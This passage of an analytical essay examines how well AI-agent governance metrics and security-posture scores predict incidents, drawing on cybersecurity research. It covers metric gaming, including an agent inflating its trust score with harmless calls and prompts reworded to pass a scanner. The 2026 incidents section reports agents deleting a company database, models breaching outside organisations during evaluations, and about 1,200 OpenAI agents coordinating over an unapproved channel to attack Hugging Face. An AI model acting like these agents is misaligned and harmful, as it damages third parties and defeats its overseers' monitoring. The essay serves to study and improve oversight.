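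Changes in settings are easy to overlook. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) explains that companies can choose how the toolkit resolves conflicts between policies. For example, it can follow the rule with the highest priority, or block a call if any rule denies it. Switching from the first setting to the second could raise the number of denials even if the agent made the same requests. The toolkit also counts blocked calls separately from calls that exceeded a rate limit. If a dashboard adds the two together, a new rate limit might look like a wave of attacks. To test for such effects, the retailer can run last month's requests through this month's settings.

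Even when the retailer knows that the denied calls were harmful, it still needs to know how many harmful calls got through. Compare two explanations for the same increase:

| | Harmful calls attempted | Denied | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better blocking: first month | 500 | 240 | 260 |
| Better blocking: second month | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| More attacks: first month | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| More attacks: second month | 600 | 480 | 120 |

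The harm falls by more than 90% in the first case and doubles in the second, but the gateway's count of denials is the same in both. To tell the cases apart, the retailer has to estimate how many harmful calls were carried out, using a random sample of allowed calls or the losses it discovers later.

### Rewarding teams for the score

A count can also change meaning because people want it to go down. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target.

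Suppose two teams at the retailer each run an agent with ten real violations a month. Their detectors catch 60%, so each team reports six. The retailer then offers a bonus for halving that number:

| | Real violations | Recall | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams before the bonus | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Team A, which fixes its refund rules | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| Team B, which makes its detector less sensitive | 10 | 30% | 3 |

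Both teams earn the bonus, but only Team A has made its agent safer. Before the bonus, a fall in reported violations was fairly good evidence that real violations had fallen. Afterwards it was weaker evidence for managers, because reported violations could also fall without any drop in real ones.

Team B may have made its detector less sensitive in good faith, because the detector was raising many false alarms. But the bonus makes people more likely to choose changes that lower the count, and less likely to ask whether those changes hide anything.

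Teams can game other measures too. If the retailer rewards a low rate of violations per call, a team can add harmless calls. Five violations in 10,000 calls is a rate of 0.05%. If the agent starts looking up every customer twice, the rate falls, but there are still five violations. If the retailer rewards fewer breaches of the refund limit, a team can ask for a higher limit. If it rewards a low number of denials, a team can move jobs that are likely to be denied to a script outside the gateway.

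Automatic scores can encourage similar behaviour. Microsoft's toolkit gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls after violations and can recover with compliant behaviour. If the score recovers quickly enough, an agent might rebuild it with harmless lookups before issuing another bad refund. The toolkit can also scan prompts for weaknesses and require a minimum grade, such as a B. A developer who rewrites a prompt until it passes may have made it safer, or only found wording the scanner doesn't flag.

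The retailer can keep measuring violations but give control of the detector and the policy to people who don't receive the bonus. Those people can plant test violations each month to reveal drops in recall. The retailer can compare reported violations with disputed payments, which a team can't reduce by changing its detector. It can also reward teams for reporting problems they find in their own agents. This would raise the number of reported violations for a while, so managers would have to agree in advance not to treat the increase as a failure.

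## Whether posture findings predict incidents

No published study appears to link AI-SPM scores, or any other measure of agent governance, to later incidents. It is therefore unclear whether the refund agent, which the assessor scored at 50%, is more likely to have an incident than an agent that scores 90%. The closest evidence comes from ordinary computer security, where researchers and insurers have compared organisations' security measures with the breaches they suffered.

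### Forecasting breaches from outside

An early attempt dates from 2015. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tried to forecast which organisations would have a security incident, using only signs that an outsider can see. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network:

- the share of its systems with each of five configuration faults, such as website certificates that browsers don't trust;
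- the number of its internet addresses on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning on each of 60 days;
- how severe the bad periods in those blacklist counts were, how long they lasted and how often they returned;
- the number of internet addresses it had.

The team used more than 1,000 incident reports from three public databases, covering mid-2013 to the end of 2014. They trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. At one setting, it flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those with no reported incident. On the largest database, it did about as well forecasting up to a year ahead as one month ahead.

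These rates are less useful for predicting whether a single organisation will have an incident, because reported incidents are rare. Suppose one organisation in 1,000 reports an incident. Among a million organisations, the program would flag 900 of the 1,000 victims, but also 99,900 of the others. Fewer than 1% of the flagged organisations would report an incident, so a manager whose company was flagged couldn't conclude that a breach was coming. Flagged organisations would still be about 80 times as likely to report an incident as unflagged ones, which could help an insurer with thousands of customers set its prices.

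The results also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.85, the program would have flagged four of the five largest breaches of 2014. Home Depot scored exactly 0.85 and Target scored 0.84, so moving the cut-off by 0.01 would have either missed Home Depot or added Target.

When Liu and colleagues trained the program on one kind of measurement at a time, configuration faults were the worst predictor of incidents. The best predictors were statistics on how the blacklist counts changed over time. Among these, how long problems lasted and how often they returned mattered about twice as much as how large they were. The team's explanation is that an organisation's people and processes change slowly, so its past response to problems is a good guide to the future. If the same is true of agents, the number of days the retailer took to replace its payment key might predict incidents better than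 the number of controls it failed on one day.

Most of the incidents were attacks on websites, which may be why untrusted certificates were the best predictor among the five faults. But a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause. Liu and colleagues treat such faults as signs that an organisation lacks the policies or technology to catch its own mistakes. Replacing the certificates might therefore lower an organisation's predicted risk without making it much safer.

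### Insured firms' controls and claims

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has information from inside the companies it studies, because its clients answer a long questionnaire about their controls. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compared these answers with a year of US insurance claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims included notices of events that caused no insured loss. For each control, the company calculated a "signal strength":

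signal strength = P(claim | no control) / P(claim | control)

A value of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have a claim. Across all industries, 9.6% of firms had one. Combining that rate with the signal strength and the share of firms that had each control gives approximate claim rates for firms with and without it:

| Control | Signal strength | Firms with it | Claim rate with it | Claim rate without it |
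|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that keeps resetting systems to secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% | 8% | 45% |
| Central management of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 5% | 11% |
| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 1.76 | 89% | 9% | 16% |

Hardening has by far the strongest signal, but nearly every firm passes, so a pass lowers the estimated claim rate only from 9.6% to about 8%. A failure is much more informative, although the estimate for failures is based on just 4% of the firms. For management of administrator rights, a pass is more informative than a failure because most firms lack it, and a pass more than halves the estimated claim rate. An AI-SPM score that gives both findings a fixed weight can't reflect this difference.

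Patching high-severity flaws within a week had a signal strength of 2.19, but patching critical flaws, which are more dangerous, had only 1.57. Firms that patch high-severity flaws within a week may be unusually careful in other ways too, which is a more plausible explanation than that fixing the worse flaws helps less.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, did worse still. Requiring it for administrators had a signal strength of 0.85 and requiring it for sensitive data had 0.84, so firms with either control had slightly more claims than firms without it. Only firms that also required it for remote access had clearly fewer claims, with a combined signal strength of 1.44.

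The same control looks almost perfect in studies of individual accounts. Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed 18 studies of security controls in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, including one which found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise for Microsoft accounts by 99%. Both results can be right, because a company may protect most of its accounts but leave one open, or it may face attackers who know how to get around the protection. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one, which is a problem for any score built from yes-or-no findings.

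More recent results agree. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication were 9% less likely to be breached than firms with weaker versions. It also found that each 25% increase in the share of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection, software that looks for attacks on a computer, was associated with a further 10% decrease in that likelihood. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), firms that let this software block attacks were even less likely to be breached. Multi-factor authentication had become so common that having it no longer distinguished one firm from another.

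These studies test controls separately. Marsh McLennan has also tested something closer to a posture score, the overall security rating that Bitsight sells based on outside scans. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes how Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with incidents and claims from 2018 to 2021. The overall rating and 13 of its components had a statistically significant correlation with incidents, and patching speed had the strongest correlation among the components. Woods and Seymour report that the overall rating predicted claims better than patching speed did, so combining findings can add information.

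Bitsight's summary doesn't give the size of the differences. In a large enough sample, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. With 180,000 firms in each of two groups, for example, the difference between claim rates of 1.0% and 1.1% would be significant, but few managers would change their plans because of it.

### Why careful firms can look worse

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the security control and the outcome. In one study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a company restore its files, so the likely explanation is that companies that adopt it also tend to keep better backups and plan for emergencies.

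Marsh McLennan found in 2025 that firms that regularly practised responding to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, even though a response plan is mainly useful once a breach has begun. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better security elsewhere. Alternatively, firms with good security may be more likely to hold the exercises.

Confounding can also make a useful control look harmful. Companies often buy protection after an attack, and the companies most attractive to attackers have the most reason to buy it. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), found this pattern in a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms. The survey asked about 20 precautions and whether the firm had handled a cyber attack in the previous year. Among the 993 firms in the analysis, each additional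 precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, even after adjusting for firm size, industry and internet use.

The team used an instrumental variable to separate cause from effect. Such a variable changes how many precautions firms take but, ideally, affects incidents in no other way. Israel's cyber directorate published security guidance in June 2017, at least a year and a half before the period in which the survey counted incidents. Firms that fully implemented the guidance had probably adopted more of their precautions before that period began.

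| | Fully implemented the guidance | Did so partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of precautions | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Had an incident | 42% | 49% |

The firms that followed the guidance took an average of 1.1 more precautions than the others, and their incident rate was 7 percentage points lower. If the extra precautions account for the whole difference, each one lowered the rate by about 6 points. After adjusting for the firms' other characteristics, Gandal and colleagues estimated a reduction of 4.7 points per precaution. The correction reversed the sign of the result.

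For large, high-revenue firms that sold online and used cloud services, the team estimated that six basic precautions together cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. This estimate is very uncertain, since its standard error means the true effect could plausibly range from a very large reduction to an increase of about 5 percentage points.

The method also works only if the guidance affects incidents solely through the precautions that the survey counted. Gandal and colleagues interpret following the guidance as a sign of a vigilant firm, but a vigilant firm probably also trains its staff well and reads its alarms. The estimated effect of the precautions would then include the benefits of that work. Some firms may also have followed the guidance because of an earlier attack, which would make the precautions look less effective than they are.

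*SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of research on measuring cyber risk, explains such reversals with a causal model in which harm depends on an organisation's threats and exposure as well as its security. No single number measures any of these directly, so researchers have to estimate each from several indicators. Simple comparisons gave the absurd result that spending more on security or installing updates went with more compromises. Once studies accounted for threat and exposure, security became an important part of the explanation, especially when they measured it in several ways.

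Exposure can matter far more than security. In a study of web hosting companies that Woods and Seymour describe, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, while dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. *Cyber Risk Structure*, a study by the security vendor Trend Micro, found that pressure from attackers was more strongly associated with damage than exposure was.

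An AI-SPM vendor that compared its customers' agents without allowing for this could easily mislead them. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that writes product descriptions. It has few controls, and nobody attacks it because it can't move money. The refund agent has more controls and more incidents. A simple comparison would suggest that the controls were causing the incidents.

### Missing incidents and commercial interests

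A study can count only the incidents that somebody notices and reports. Liu and colleagues believe that organisations report few of their breaches, so some of the "non-victims" in their data were probably victims. To test whether such errors mattered, they relabelled randomly chosen victims as non-victims, and the program's performance didn't change. But real under-reporting isn't random, because a company with better monitoring notices more of its incidents. It can therefore look less safe than a company that misses most of its own.

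The Israeli survey reduced one source of bias by making participation compulsory, and 81% of firms responded. It still relied on firms' own accounts, and it counted failed attacks as incidents if a security team had to handle them. A firm with no security team might not know about such attacks. Only about 10% of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm, so the study couldn't show whether precautions reduce losses. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that harm is the outcome policymakers most need to measure, which makes this a serious gap.

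Insurance claims are better evidence of harm, but they cover only insured companies and what those companies tell their insurers. Several of the studies also have commercial ties. Marsh McLennan uses its results in a model of clients' potential losses, and Bitsight uses them to promote its ratings. Two of the researchers on the 2015 forecasting study worked for QuadMetrics, which sold risk ratings. Woods and Seymour both have positions at the cyber insurer Coalition, and their review includes one of Coalition's own studies.

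These interests don't make the results wrong. An insurer has good reason to get the analysis right, because it loses money if it misjudges which customers will have claims. It has less reason to publish a finding that a control it favours doesn't work. Marsh McLennan did publish the poor result for multi-factor authentication, which makes its report more credible. Bitsight had no access to the claims data in the study of its ratings, so it couldn't have adjusted the analysis in its own favour. However, other researchers can't check either study without the underlying data. Of the 18 studies that Woods and Seymour found, 11 came from industry.

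### The sceptical case

Some researchers doubt that anyone can put a useful number on security at all. Their case has four premises:

1. People can observe failures of security, but not security itself.
2. A security score therefore needs testing against real failures.
3. The designers of scores rarely do this.
4. Attackers change their methods, so a score that predicted last year's failures may not predict next year's.

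If all four are true, a score deserves little trust as a measure of how secure a system is.

Cormac Herley's *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) develops the first premise. No observation can prove that a system is secure, although a successful attack proves that it was insecure, so nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. Suppose a consultant tells the retailer that no refund agent is secure without human approval of large refunds. If an agent without approval goes a year without losses, the consultant can call it lucky. If an agent with approval loses money, the consultant can say that approval is necessary but not sufficient. Since no result counts against the rule, it's easy to add to a checklist and hard to remove.

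Herley's argument is a good reason to distrust a dashboard that labels an agent "secure", but it doesn't rule out comparing the loss rates of agents that pass and fail a control. The claim that agents without human approval will lose more money than similar agents with it could turn out to be false. Marsh McLennan's signal strengths are comparisons of this kind, and for two of its three questions about multi-factor authentication, the result was on the side of 1 that associates the control with more incidents.

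The second premise needs defending because designers often test their methods in other ways. For example, they can prove that a policy engine always applies its rules correctly. But Woods and Seymour report from an earlier review that such a proof protects a real system only if the mathematical model closely matches that system. A proof about the retailer's gateway would not cover the script that bypasses it.

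Studies of imagined cases have a similar weakness. Researchers evaluating Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls, invented four companies and checked them against 200 randomly chosen software flaws. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that affected the companies. This doesn't show what share of real attacks the scheme would stop, because the researchers assumed that the companies installed patches promptly, and because attackers don't choose flaws at random and only ever use about 5% of them.

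Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) supports the third premise. He surveyed work on quantifying security from 1981 to 2008 and found that the validity of most methods was unclear, because their designers hadn't tested them against real data. Many methods also borrowed assumptions from fields such as economics and reliability engineering without showing that they held for security. One such assumption is that failures are independent, which caused trouble with the retailer's ten identical agents.

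The evidence has improved since 2009. The forecasting study, the Israeli survey and the insurance studies all compare security measures with what happened to real organisations. But according to Woods and Seymour, Woods and Böhme concluded in 2021 that the evidence couldn't show which measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour's later review is more positive, mainly because it includes industry studies. It ranks reducing the number of ways into a network first and fast patching second. Verendel's criticism still fully applies to AI-SPM scores.

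The fourth premise is partly true. The forecasting program still worked up to a year after its measurements, perhaps because careless organisations tend to stay careless even as attacks change. That is some evidence that not every score quickly becomes useless. However, the study covered less than two years of incidents, and the technology around agents changes faster than the certificates and mail servers the study measured.

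### What is known about agents

Most figures on how often agents cause incidents come from surveys. In a 2025 survey sponsored by SailPoint, which sells identity security software, 80% of respondents said their companies' agents had taken unintended actions. The survey reports respondents' answers, not verified incidents. An unintended action could be anything from opening the wrong file to revealing a password, and a company with no logs might truthfully answer that it knew of none. The sponsor also benefits if readers conclude that agents need more supervision.

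Even a perfect survey of this kind couldn't show whether posture scores predict incidents. Researchers would have to record agents' scores first and then compare the incidents that followed. If 2% of agents that pass a control and 4% of those that fail it have an incident each year, the study would need about 1,100 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many of the agents used the same model, since their failures wouldn't be independent.

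The retailer can't run such a study on its own agents, but a large vendor or insurer might be able to. The vendor or insurer would also have to record how much money and data each agent could reach and how many strangers could send it text. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake of blaming controls for the attacks that led companies to adopt them.

### Three incidents from 2026

Individual incidents can at least show whether an assessor would have been looking in the right place.

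An AI agent deleted a database belonging to a company called PocketOS, much as other agents had done in the Replit and Terraform incidents. An agent can delete a database only if it can use a credential that permits deletion, so testing the agent's effective permissions should have revealed the exposure. Testing whether the same credential could delete the backups would have shown how much the company stood to lose.

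Least privilege was already standard advice, but companies weren't necessarily checking it. In Marsh McLennan's data from 2020 and 2021, only about a third of firms centrally managed administrator rights on employees' computers, a much older problem than limiting agents' access. The check also has to cover any keys the agent could find in the company's files, because the agent's own settings wouldn't list them.

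The second case involved agents that were still being tested. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had, according to the company, breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations of the models' hacking skills, in incidents dating back to April. A failed isolation test, in which an engineer tries to reach the outside world from inside the test environment, would have been the most useful finding. Isolating such environments is an old practice in security research, but it's unclear how often AI companies tested the isolation before running an evaluation.

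Assessing the models alone would not have revealed this problem, because the same model can be safe to test in a sealed environment and dangerous to test in one connected to the internet. An inventory limited to agents in everyday use would have left out these agents.

The third case also began with an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers.

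An isolation test could have shown beforehand that the agents could reach outside systems, and a separate test could have shown that they could reach one another. The second test was probably less common, because companies usually worry about what an agent can do to their systems, not what it can tell another copy of itself. Microsoft's Defender looks for agents that a company has set up to direct others, but these agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved.

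Separate reports on the 1,200 agents could have listed each agent's tools and permissions correctly and still missed most of what mattered, which was that the agents were working together. To find that, an assessor would have needed a map of the connections between agents and a combined record of their messages.

The relevant weakness is easy to find after an incident because the investigator knows where to look. Beforehand, it may have been one of hundreds on a list. Many other agents probably had overly powerful credentials or poorly sealed environments without an incident occurring.

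Suppose investigators study ten incidents and find that the agent had an overly powerful credential in nine of them. That sounds like strong evidence that such credentials are dangerous, but it depends on how common they are:

| Agents with an overly powerful credential | Incidents per 1,000 agents with one | Incidents per 1,000 agents without one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 30 | 1.4 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

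In the first row, agents with the credential have incidents about 21 times as often as agents without it. In the second, the credential doesn't affect how often incidents happen, although it could still make each one more harmful. The ten incident reports would be identical in both cases. Investigators would have to examine the 990 agents that had no incident to tell the two cases apart.
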